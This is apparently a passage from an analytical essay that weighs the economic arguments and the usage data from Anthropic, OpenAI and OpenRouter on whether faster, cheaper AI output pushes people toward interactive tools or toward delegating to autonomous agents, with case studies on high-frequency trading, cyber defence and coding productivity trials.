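If all four hold, firms that leave the person out will beat firms that don't, and each improvement in the AI will widen the gap. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay in each decision. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast program could then only double the overall speed. The same thing happens in slower businesses. Suppose an AI and a person each take ten seconds per decision:

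| Speed of the AI | Time with the person | Time without | Speed gained by leaving the person out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 s | 10 s | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 11 s | 1 s | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 10.1 s | 0.1 s | 101 times |

Leaving the person out saves the same ten seconds in every row, even though the ratio in the last column rises steeply. A shop that handles 100 refund requests a day would save about 17 minutes of staff time daily, whether its AI was slow or fast. The rising ratio matters to a business that can always use more decisions, or one that gains nothing unless it is the fastest.

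Falling token prices have much the same effect. At $90 an hour, ten seconds of a person's time costs 25 cents. If the tokens for a decision also cost 25 cents, leaving the person out halves the cost. If they cost 2.5 cents, it cuts the cost by 91%. Either way, a supplier that leaves the person out is 25 cents cheaper per decision than one that doesn't, though customers might buy many more decisions at 2.5 cents each.

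Buyers do not always pay for speed. OpenAI and Anthropic sell output at half price to customers who are willing to wait for it.

The fourth premise matters most. Suppose a firm has an unlimited supply of decisions to make and earns $1 from each right one. The AI gets 95% right alone and 99% right with a person's help. At the original speeds, and ignoring the person's wage, leaving the person out pays as long as a mistake costs less than about $10. If the AI becomes ten times faster, that limit rises to about $17.50. More speed can never raise it above $19, because beyond that the AI loses money on average when it works alone, and working faster only increases the loss. An AI that got 99% right alone would raise that maximum to $99. In this example, greater speed strengthens the incentive to remove the person, but the AI's accuracy alone determines how costly mistakes can be before removing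 the person stops being profitable at any speed.

Gwern cites "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs, as evidence that people add little. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

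Human partners in chess stopped being useful mainly because the programs' moves had become better than their judgement, and speed mattered less. But chess has a fixed goal and an undisputed result within hours, and a mistake loses one game at most. A firm that wants to know whether its lawyers still improve on an AI's contracts may have to wait years for a dispute to test them.

Gwern also points out that human error now causes most airline accidents, and doubts that pilots make flying safer on balance. Accident records are a poor test of this because they leave out the accidents that pilots prevented. Gwern argues more convincingly that people who only check an AI lose the skill to correct it, much as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation. Rapid growth can also reduce the human role. The US Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that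 the pilots it had were starting to approve decisions without checking them.

Gwern concludes that buyers will choose agents "unless they're considerably worse". Gwern thinks regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow this change but won't remove the pressure for it.

### Does acting make an AI more capable?

Gwern's second argument is that an AI learns faster if it can choose what to do. Imagine that a machine part fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an AI has to find that temperature to within one degree. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them. If it chooses each test, it can start at 500 degrees, see whether the part fails, discard half the range and repeat. Ten tests narrow the range to less than one degree, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. More generally, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an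 error of *e* from roughly 1/*e* to roughly log(1/*e*).

AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, is another of Gwern's examples. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself, trying positions that had never come up in human games, and became better than any human.

Gwern adds a short proof that agents can't do worse than tools. An agent can choose to only give advice, so it can do whatever a tool can, and sometimes more. Gwern acknowledges that the proof requires the agent to learn when not to act. The proof also counts only what the AI achieves and leaves out the damage its actions can do while it is still learning.

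Many of the actions in Gwern's essay don't affect the outside world. They include choosing which examples to train on, which part of an image to examine and how long to compute before answering. An AI could do all of this and still only advise a doctor. Running tests does affect a programmer's computer, and a coding agent that runs them can find mistakes that a chatbot would miss. But it can run them just as well while the programmer watches. The second argument therefore favours AI that acts over AI that only talks, but the pressure to remove the person comes mainly from the first argument.

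### Reasons to keep tools and people

Barak (2023), in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, thinks of a text-predicting language model as a forklift for intelligence. A person driving a forklift can lift more than the strongest weightlifter, so it makes sense to treat strength as a property of the person and the forklift together. The language model's driver may be a person or an AI agent built from the same model with a little extra training.

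On this view, tools and agents specialise instead of competing. Prediction provides most of the intelligence because a model can learn from trillions of words without waiting to see the results of its actions. Barak estimated that the predictor used 99.9% of the computing power behind systems like GPT-3.5. Companies now use far more computing power to train models by trial and error, so the predictor's share is probably lower.

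Barak does not claim that people must stay involved or that tools would bring the same economic benefits as agents. The forklift comparison undermines Gwern's second argument, since models became very capable before they did much as agents. It does not affect his first, because a firm can still save time by putting an AI in control.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a limited job, rather than one agent that pursues its own goals. Gwern summarises the economic claim as a prediction that narrow tools will win despite the benefits of agency. Coding products, such as Cognition's specialised models for code search, provide some support.

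But nobody has to supervise those services. One service can find the faulty tax calculation, another can fix it and a third can test the fix while the programmer is asleep. Drexler predicts how engineers will divide up the AI's work, and his prediction is compatible with a lot of delegation. He doesn't dismiss the worries about agents either. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying "their importance is assumed, not debated".

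A better reason to keep people involved is that they often don't know exactly what they want. Gwern argues that nobody really wants directions from Google Maps, because people would rather arrive without driving. That is true of someone who knows where they are going, but a tourist may notice a coast road next to the suggested motorway and decide to spend the afternoon there. Karnofsky's tool lets the tourist change plans, whereas a car that set off at once would have taken the motorway.

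This is a reason to involve people in choosing the goal, which may not take long. Once the tourist has picked the coast road, the car can drive. Claude Code sessions show a similar split between planning and execution. Competition could remove people from execution while leaving them in charge of planning.

The economist David Autor (2024) is more optimistic about human work. He compares AI to a calculator or a chainsaw and argues that tools generally help people apply their expertise instead of replacing it. He thinks AI could let workers with basic professional training make decisions that now require a doctor or a lawyer. If so, a firm that kept people involved could improve quality and might also pay them less than it would pay experts. But Autor is describing what AI could do if people use it well, and he doesn't show that those uses will be the most profitable.

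*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* revisits Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the normal form of advanced AI. The first popular chatbots fitted it well, since they only answered questions. Karnofsky was also right that programmers could separate calculation from action, since a harness can ask the user before it runs a command. But companies then built harnesses that run commands without asking. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same explanation for this choice as Gwern, that agents make business sense and users want them. Models also became much more capable during those years, so the spread of agents doesn't show how much of the demand came from speed or price.

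### RAND's two economies

Gwern's argument is about which firms win. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) asks how much faster a whole economy would grow with agents than with tools alone. The report compares two extremes. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI can also do any job by itself at least as well as a person.

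The two economies produce goods and services according to these formulas:

Tool World output = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *H*)^0.65

Agent World output = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*H* + *wN*))^0.65

*K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology, *H* is the number of human workers and *N* is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of *w* people, where *w* is between 1 and 10. If there is one agent for every worker and *w* is 1, the labour supply doubles and output rises by 57%.

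Research raises *A* in both worlds, though new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10–90% more productive. In Agent World, each agent doing research counts as 1 to 20 human researchers, and firms can add agents by buying more computing power.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years from 2025 to 2045, with uncertain quantities drawn at random from wide ranges:

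| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and the median difference is 2.6 points. By 2045 its economy is about 3.6 times as large on average, but a minority of runs with explosive growth raise that average. An economy that grew at the median rate of 4.6% for 20 years would be only about 1.7 times as large as one that grew at 2.0%.

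Much of the gap comes from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. The number of people limits the workforce in Tool World, where population growth slows from 0.7% to 0.5% a year. Agent World has no such limit, so it is unsurprising that it usually grows faster, as Sytsma notes. In Tool World, AI also raises output only by helping researchers. If it let every accountant and builder do twice as much work, the formula would not count the gain directly. This omission matters here because making ordinary workers more productive is the main economic promise of interactive AI.

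Tool World grows faster in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In those runs, agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce, so the economy never has enough agents to make up for their limited abilities.

The growth gap depends most on how many agents a unit of computing power can run, which Sytsma varied 1,000-fold. This number is closely related to the price of inference, so cheap output has a large role in the model. Waiting time has no role, and an agent's speed matters only because it affects how much work the agent does.

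Agents hardly raise growth when they make up less than a quarter of researchers. The explosive growth comes when they make up 90% or more, and a firm that delegates a few more tasks to coding agents is far from that situation.

Sytsma assumes that agents have been made safe and that workers move smoothly into other jobs. Tool World would need safety or other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output, depending on how cautious the decision-maker is, to offset the growth it gives up by 2045. Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest because the harm avoided could include human extinction.

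The model has a single economy without rival firms or countries. It therefore gives an idea of how large the reward for using agents could be, but can't show that competition would force anyone to pursue it.

### When milliseconds decide

High-frequency trading comes closest to meeting all of Gwern's premises. Trading firms use programs that buy and sell shares within a tiny fraction of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade, and the first firm to react to news gets the profit.

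On 1 August 2012, the American firm Knight Capital started using new trading software. A technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers, where old code began sending erroneous orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, the firm made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 a second.

Gwern finds the Knight disaster unsurprising, because a trading firm can't stay profitable with many people in the loop, and those it has may not find the fault before the losses mount. The details support this view. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly.

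So having more people watching would not have been enough. An automatic limit on the firm's total orders could have stopped the losses much sooner, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate safeguards of this kind. Competition also penalised Knight, which needed an emergency rescue and merged with a rival the next year. But this happened only after the accident, and until then the fast system had looked like good business.

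Knight's software was not advanced AI. In *Tools want to become agents*, a discussion of whether tool AIs would try to turn themselves into agents, one commenter compares high-frequency trading programs to a shotgun rigged to fire when someone opens a door. The programs follow simple instructions and are mostly fast. Trading is a fairly clean test of speed's effect because firms removed people from individual trades long before the programs had anything like human judgement.

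The reward for speed also depends on the rules of the market. Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two investments that follow the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price of one moves first, traders can profit by buying or selling the other before it catches up. As traders spent heavily to become faster, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit per opportunity for whoever acted first hardly changed.

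Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry them out together in an auction at a single price. A trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster than another would gain an advantage only if news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, which is 0.1% of the time. Otherwise both orders would reach the same auction, and the trader who offered the better price would win.

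No trading firm could make this change alone, because a firm that slowed down under the present rules would lose to the others. An exchange or a regulator has to change the rules for everyone. Most large exchanges have kept continuous trading, so firms still compete on speed.

Batch auctions every tenth of a second would not bring people back into individual trades, because nobody can review an order that quickly. They would remove the reward for being a millisecond faster than another program, but programs would still be faster than people. An exchange would have to wait minutes between auctions to give people time to decide, which would delay traders who wanted to buy or sell sooner.

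### How many markets are races?

Fast language models make little difference to trading races like these. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, found that races for shares in large British companies typically last 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A model that writes 1,000 tokens per second takes a thousandth of a second to write one token, which is enough time for at least 100 such races in a row. Simple programs had therefore already won in the market that best fits Gwern's argument, and a model with ten times the output speed would still be too slow to compete there.

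Competition on speed pushes people out only when the fastest competitor takes most of the reward and the gap between competitors is shorter than the time a person needs to decide. Auctions for online advertising meet both conditions, since software sells each space while the web page loads. Most office work meets neither. A customer who expects an insurance decision this week will not change insurer because a rival answers ten seconds sooner, and an online shop does not lose its business to a rival that fixes a tax bug first. The main reason to remove people from such work is to save their wages, which is worthwhile only if the wages exceed the value of their checks.

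Cyber defence lies somewhere in between. An attacker who breaks into one computer usually tries to move on to others, and the defender has to cut off the first machine before that happens. The *2026 Global Threat Report* from the security company CrowdStrike puts the average time that criminals took to move on at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. An analyst who needs ten minutes to look into an alert would be in time to stop the average attacker but not the fastest.

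A company can let software cut off a suspicious machine immediately and have an analyst examine it afterwards. Whether this makes sense depends on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose an attack that spreads costs $100,000, an automatic response always stops it and an analyst would always be too late. If cutting off an employee's laptop by mistake costs $50, the automatic response saves money if at least one alert in 2,000 is real. If the machine holds a hospital's patient records and cutting it off by mistake costs $20,000, about one alert in six has to be real.

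A hospital could therefore let software disconnect laptops on its own but require a person's approval before it disconnects the records system, at least until the alerts become more reliable. Analysts would no longer decide what to do about each laptop, but someone would still have to decide in advance which machines the software may disconnect without approval.

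## What do usage records show people choosing?

Most office work doesn't have to be done as fast as possible, so the people who do it have some choice about how closely to supervise an AI. The companies that run the models log those choices. If cheap, fast output favours interactive use, the records should show people sending many small requests, stepping in often and working with one agent at a time. If it favours delegation, they should show each request setting off more work, and people approving fewer actions and running several agents at once. Better models would also encourage delegation, even if speed and price stayed the same.

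### Turn length in Claude Code

In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suspects the fall came from changes in who was using the product and for what, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

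Faster output shortens turns even if people delegate as much as before. In TraceLab, the model accounts for 41% of the average turn's duration. At that share, making the model 2.5 times as fast would cut a 45-minute turn to about 34 minutes. Delegation may therefore have increased even though the median turn length was stable, because a 45-second turn would have come to contain more work if output got faster during those months.

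A long turn can also contain little work. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch analysed separate Claude Code data and found a median session of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. One of the longest runs lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another agent checked something every ten minutes and produced no output.

The two studies seem to differ on how much capability matters. In Anthropic's data, the longest turns grew steadily, with no jump when a new model came out. In the other dataset, the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.7 jumped to more than 150 minutes soon after its release, which jellyfishresearch takes as a sign that new models extend how long agents can run. But they then settled near 90 minutes, within the 70 to 100 minutes typical of Opus 4.6. The initial jump may only reflect people trying the new model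 on unusually large jobs for a few weeks.

Usage by Anthropic's own staff is better evidence for capability. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Even so, Anthropic thinks that people give its models less autonomy than the models could handle. If so, something other than capability is limiting how much people delegate. It could be price or speed, but it could just as well be trust or habit.

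### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experienced Claude Code users turn off manual approval about twice as often as beginners, but they also interrupt more, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. If interruptions are independent and equally likely on each turn, the chance of at least one in a four-turn session is 31% for experienced users and 19% for beginners.

Each hypothesis can claim half of this result. Fewer approvals are what delegation predicts, and more interruptions are what interactive use predicts. The groups also differ in experience, not in what they pay or how long they wait. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the change may come from people finding a setting that suits them better. (Whether either kind of supervision catches serious errors is a separate question.)

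The reasons for interrupting Claude give some direct evidence on speed. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If that share holds for experienced users, they interrupt for these reasons in about 1.5% of turns, so slowness rarely makes people stop the agent. Slowness may still change what people do. Someone bored by a slow agent can open another window and leave the agent running, as most of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed had done.

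On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of all the cases where it stopped itself, it asked the user to choose between approaches. Cheaper tokens would not remove these pauses, although a more capable model might need fewer of them.

Anthropic looked at individual tool calls made outside Claude Code, through its public programming interface. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of those on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The true figures are probably lower, since the model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none.

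jellyfishresearch reports a much steeper decline in supervision. It counts supervision as low when a person is active for at most 30% of a turn, which was true of 9% of ordinary turns and 83% of the very longest. Much of that difference is arithmetic. Two minutes of attention is half of a four-minute turn but only 2% of a 94-minute one.

### Who makes the decisions

Counting decisions is a better way to measure delegation than counting minutes. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 found that people made most of the planning decisions but few of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and 2,400 words of output.

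The number of actions Claude took per turn depended on who made the decisions. Claude took about eight when people made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions. So even users who kept close control over how the work was done were handing over several steps at a time.

People who knew more about the task handed over more of it. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and 600 words, and an expert's to twelve actions and 3,200 words. Experts also bring different work, so Anthropic adjusted for the kind of task, its value, the user's occupation, the model and other factors. After that adjustment, each step up its five-point scale of expertise added only 9% more actions. That comes to 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

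The work changed during those seven months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what a freelancer would charge, rose by 27%. If people delegated more in April than in October, it may have been because they brought Claude different jobs.

The study also leaves out non-interactive use, where a script or another program starts Claude Code without a person at the keyboard. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity. It is probably the most delegated use, so the averages overstate how interactive Claude Code use is.

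### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, divides conversations into automation, where the user asks Claude to complete a task with little further input, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about 50% of use on the Claude.ai chat website. In *The Anthropic Economic Index Report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) again found chat use almost evenly split, with augmentation slightly ahead.

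Automation in this sense includes "feedback loops", in which someone asks Claude to edit an email, reads the result and asks for a more casual version. That person is checking every step, so automation is not the same as delegation. A programmer who keeps pasting error messages into a chat could also count as automating the work while supervising all of it.

People may also be delegating more in other products, which the even split in chat would not reflect. The Decoder reports that coding still made up 35% of use on Claude.ai in the February 2026 data but was moving to the programming interface, where Claude Code accounts for a growing share. The chat figures no longer include the most delegable work once people move it there.

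For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) compared its products by having a model rate, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code scored higher than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, on 26 of 31 types of output. The average gap was 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

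Better models explain only part of the gap. Claude Code users choose Opus, the more capable model, in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% in chat and Cowork, but among people who used Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Output speed probably doesn't explain the rest, since the same model should write at about the same speed in each product. The remaining explanations are the harness and the user's intentions. A writer who wants to work through a draft line by line will probably open a chat window, and one who wants only the finished post may open Claude Code. The comparison can't show whether Claude Code encourages people to delegate or attracts people who already want to.

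### How far agents have spread

OpenAI's data show how unevenly people have taken up agents. In Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of the company's own products, the number of people who used Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. The figures below are for June:

| | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
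| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

On personal accounts, about a sixth of all output came through Codex, from fewer than one user in a hundred. On average, these users must have generated roughly 20 times as much text in Codex as the average user did in ChatGPT. Usage is also concentrated inside firms. Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens for engineers on business accounts, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's. Someone looking only at token counts could therefore conclude that a profession has switched to agents when most of its members still mainly chat.

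Only 60.3% of Codex turns used a tool, so using Codex does not always mean delegating. 21.9% of ChatGPT turns also used one, so each product handles some of the work people associate with the other.

People seem to be giving Codex bigger jobs over time. In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled personal users sent at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. According to OpenAI's summary, 80.6% had made at least one request that would take a person more than half an hour.

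These numbers would also rise if people sent Codex more requests of the same kind, which could explain the whole increase. If one request in a hundred is an eight-hour job, someone who sends two requests a month has a 2% chance of including at least one, and someone who sends thirty has a 26% chance. The share of requests that are large would be a better measure of delegation.

People also mix the two ways of working within a conversation. Johnston and colleagues found that the first request was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person over an hour. Users tend to hand over a large task first and then refine the result in smaller steps, much as OpenAI predicted when it said the two would blend.

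People who aren't programmers now use agents too. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June. About 20% were knowledge workers, and their numbers were growing more than three times as fast as developers'. Knowledge workers mostly use Codex for tasks such as reports and spreadsheets.

Personal agents go further because they can act without a new request each time. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026) quotes chief executive Mark Zuckerberg as saying that more than 10 million people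 in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half. That is a fast start, but the figure doesn't show how many people delegate tasks to Muse, and some may have tried it only once.

### Most tokens now come from agents

Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage records cover only their own customers. OpenRouter passes requests on to models from about 70 suppliers, so its records cover a wider range of models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents sent 79% of tokens on the platform by November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. Over the same period, the platform's weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens.

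These figures imply that agent traffic grew roughly 190-fold, while all other traffic grew about 12-fold, from around 4.4 trillion tokens a week to 52 trillion. 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports the same pattern over a shorter period. Agents and people used equal numbers of tokens on 6 February, and by 10 August agent use had risen 14-fold and human use 2.8-fold. Agents are coming to account for most of the tokens used, but there is no sign of people giving up interactive use.

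Token counts exaggerate how much more work agents do, because an agent's harness resends the whole history with every call. According to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), agents used about seven times as many tokens as people in late September. Just under 90% of the agents' tokens were cached text that the model had already processed, and only about 1% were output, compared with about 12% for people. Models on OpenRouter were therefore still writing more for people than for agents, with about 12 output tokens for people and 7 for agents (1% of 700) per 100 tokens of human traffic.

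Output is also an imperfect measure, since a short command can start an hour of computation. Still, measuring by output shows how much the answer depends on the unit of measurement.

OpenRouter's definition of an agent also covers much more than delegated use. OpenRouter sorts the keys that customers use to access models into agentic, human and mixed, based on signals such as how often they call tools and how quickly one request follows another. It would probably classify a programmer's key as agentic even if the programmer watches every step of a coding agent. If a model answers in two seconds instead of twenty, requests follow each other more closely, so OpenRouter may start to classify a key as agentic even though its owner works exactly as before.

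OpenRouter is not typical of AI use as a whole. Its chief operating officer, Chris Clark, estimates that it handles about 1% of the world's inference, 凤凰网 reports. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, also notes that creative roleplay is disproportionately popular there.

### Did cheaper or faster output cause the shift?

The heaviest users hand over larger jobs and run more agents at once, which is what we would expect if cheap, fast inference favoured autonomous agents. The typical user runs one agent at a time, with 45-second turns, which is closer to what we would expect if it favoured interactive tools. However, no dataset shows the effect of price or speed alone, because the users, models and products all changed at the same time.

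OpenRouter's price data come closest to testing the effect of price. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, the average price per token fell by 83%, while paid use grew 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). If price were the only cause, this would imply a price elasticity of about 2.1, meaning that use rises by roughly 2.1% for each 1% cut in price. When elasticity is above 1, total spending rises as prices fall.

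But the shift to agents can itself lower the average price. Suppose a million new input tokens cost $1 and a million reused (cached) ones cost 10 cents. If the reused share rises from 60% to 90%, the average price falls from 46 cents to 19 cents, or by 59%, although no supplier has changed a price. OpenRouter reports that the cached share of agents' tokens rose from about 60% in January to nearly 90% in September. So some of the fall in price probably resulted from agents' growing share of the traffic, or from better caching, rather than causing the shift to agents.

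Customers also seem to be responding less to price. EconoTimes gives an elasticity of 5.5 for the second quarter and 1.2 for the fourth quarter up to mid-November. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose by 39% while spending hardly changed. Customers seem to have kept to a budget and used the savings to buy more tokens. This is consistent with the argument that cheap tokens make longer runs and retries affordable, but the figures don't separate agents from people.

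OpenAI's staff can use as much AI as they like, and they delegate far more than paying customers do, as we would expect if price were the main obstacle to delegation. In one week of June, 28.6% of them ran five or more agents at the same time at least once. But they know the models unusually well, and the company trains and encourages them to use agents, which could also explain the difference.

The timing of Codex adoption at OpenAI suggests that free use was not enough to get people to adopt it. In January 2026, the company's legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex. Their use rose to about 20% of output tokens by early April, then to about 75% within a month, during a company-wide push for adoption. If these teams could already use it freely in January, price can't explain the jump. Johnston and colleagues similarly argue that capability alone doesn't determine adoption, because people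 with access to the same model use it in different ways.

There is even less evidence on speed. The most relevant comes from Anthropic's staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that their agents worked six hours for every human hour by August 2026. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the agent was waiting for a person for 80% of the time in their Claude sessions. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast model could shorten those sessions by at most a fifth. Some of the waiting may have been overnight or during meetings, and the limit would be higher if that time were excluded.

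The staff have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents rather than going back to checking each step. Managing agents rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive sessions. A faster model would give them more to read, and Wilmers and colleagues found that reading everything the agents write would already take even the non-technical employees half of their working week.

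## Do people produce more in a fast loop or by delegating?

Usage records show how people work with AI but not how much they get done, and the more popular way of working may not be the more productive. Many studies have measured output, but most compare people who use AI with people who don't. Only a few compare working in a loop with delegating, and in each of those the two groups also differ in some other way, usually in the software they use.

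### A chat assistant against an agent

The most direct comparison is a small trial from spring 2025. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) asked 20 students to solve programming problems. Each student spent 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, which completes code and answers questions in a chat panel, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs commands by itself. The order was random. The problems were bugs, new features and web research questions that existing agents had failed to solve alone.

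Students solved 25% of the problems with Copilot and 60% with the agent OpenHands. A correct solution took 25.1 minutes of the student's time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with OpenHands. But the students didn't finish any sooner with OpenHands, because a correct solution took 27.9 minutes once the agent's own working time was included.

The saving therefore depends on what the students did during the roughly 15 minutes the agent was working. As in the simple cost model, Chen and colleagues counted all the time spent with Copilot but none of the time when the agent was working. At least one student seems to have just waited, complaining "im just kind of sitting there", so the agent saved that student no time.

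The times also come from very few people. With 20 students, 25% is five correct solutions and 60% is twelve. The five students who succeeded with Copilot may have been unusually quick.

The agent's higher success rate probably came from its harness, the software around the model, rather than from a better model. OpenHands ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and students could choose the same model or others of similar ability in Copilot's chat. With Copilot, students had to install the right version of Python and the other software a project needed by hand before they could run its code. This took one student about eight minutes. OpenHands did it without being asked, and it could also run its code, read the error messages and try again. Nobody solved the web research problems with Copilot in the time allowed.

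An agent can do all of this while a person watches, so the trial supports using agents but not leaving them unsupervised. If a faster model halved the agent's 15 minutes, a student who watched the whole run would need about 20 minutes, less than with Copilot, and would still be working interactively.

The students tended to want to keep using Copilot, even though they found the agent less tiring and could do things with it that they couldn't do before. More than half (55%) understood Copilot's output better. All of them used Copilot regularly and none had tried a coding agent before, so some of this may be habit.

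### Agents with and without someone watching

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closer to comparing attended and unattended agents. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who was active in the same week a year earlier, then compared how many commits (saved bundles of related changes) the two made.

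The study covers three kinds of tool: autocomplete, attended agents and autonomous agents. The autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. These are the increases in commits 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Tool | All developers | Least active quarter | Most active quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 36% | 85% | 21% |
| Attended agents | 109% | 217% | 62% |
| Autonomous agents | 34% | 105% | 7% |

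Attended agents added three times as many commits as autonomous ones, and almost nine times as many among the busiest developers. This is weaker evidence for staying in the loop than it looks, because of how the study divides the commits.

Many developers use both kinds of agent. The study attributes to autonomous agents only the commits they make themselves, and attributes the rest of the increase to attended agents. Suppose a developer delegates a bug and uses the hour this saves to write a new feature. Delegation made the feature's commits possible, but the study counts them towards attended agents. It also counts Claude Code as an attended agent, although users can leave it to work alone for hours.

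The effect also varies by product. GitHub's attended agent raised commits by 43% and its autonomous agent by 42%. OpenAI's Codex raised them by 94% when attended and 31% when autonomous. Claude Code had the largest effect, at 199%, which pulled up the average for attended agents. Demirer and colleagues suggest that its users may be more sophisticated programmers, who would benefit more from any tool.

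The same data give some evidence that people got more from attended agents mainly because the models improved, and not just because they had more practice. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, its effect fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. The effect of autocomplete didn't grow in 2022, when the model behind it stayed the same.

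Another way to compare the two modes is to ask what agents add for people who already work interactively with AI. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, looked at open-source projects that began to receive pull requests from agents, mostly in spring and early summer 2025. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that other people can review before it joins the project. In 401 of the projects there was no trace of an AI code editor, and in 117 developers had used one before the agents arrived. The researchers compared each group with similar projects without agents:

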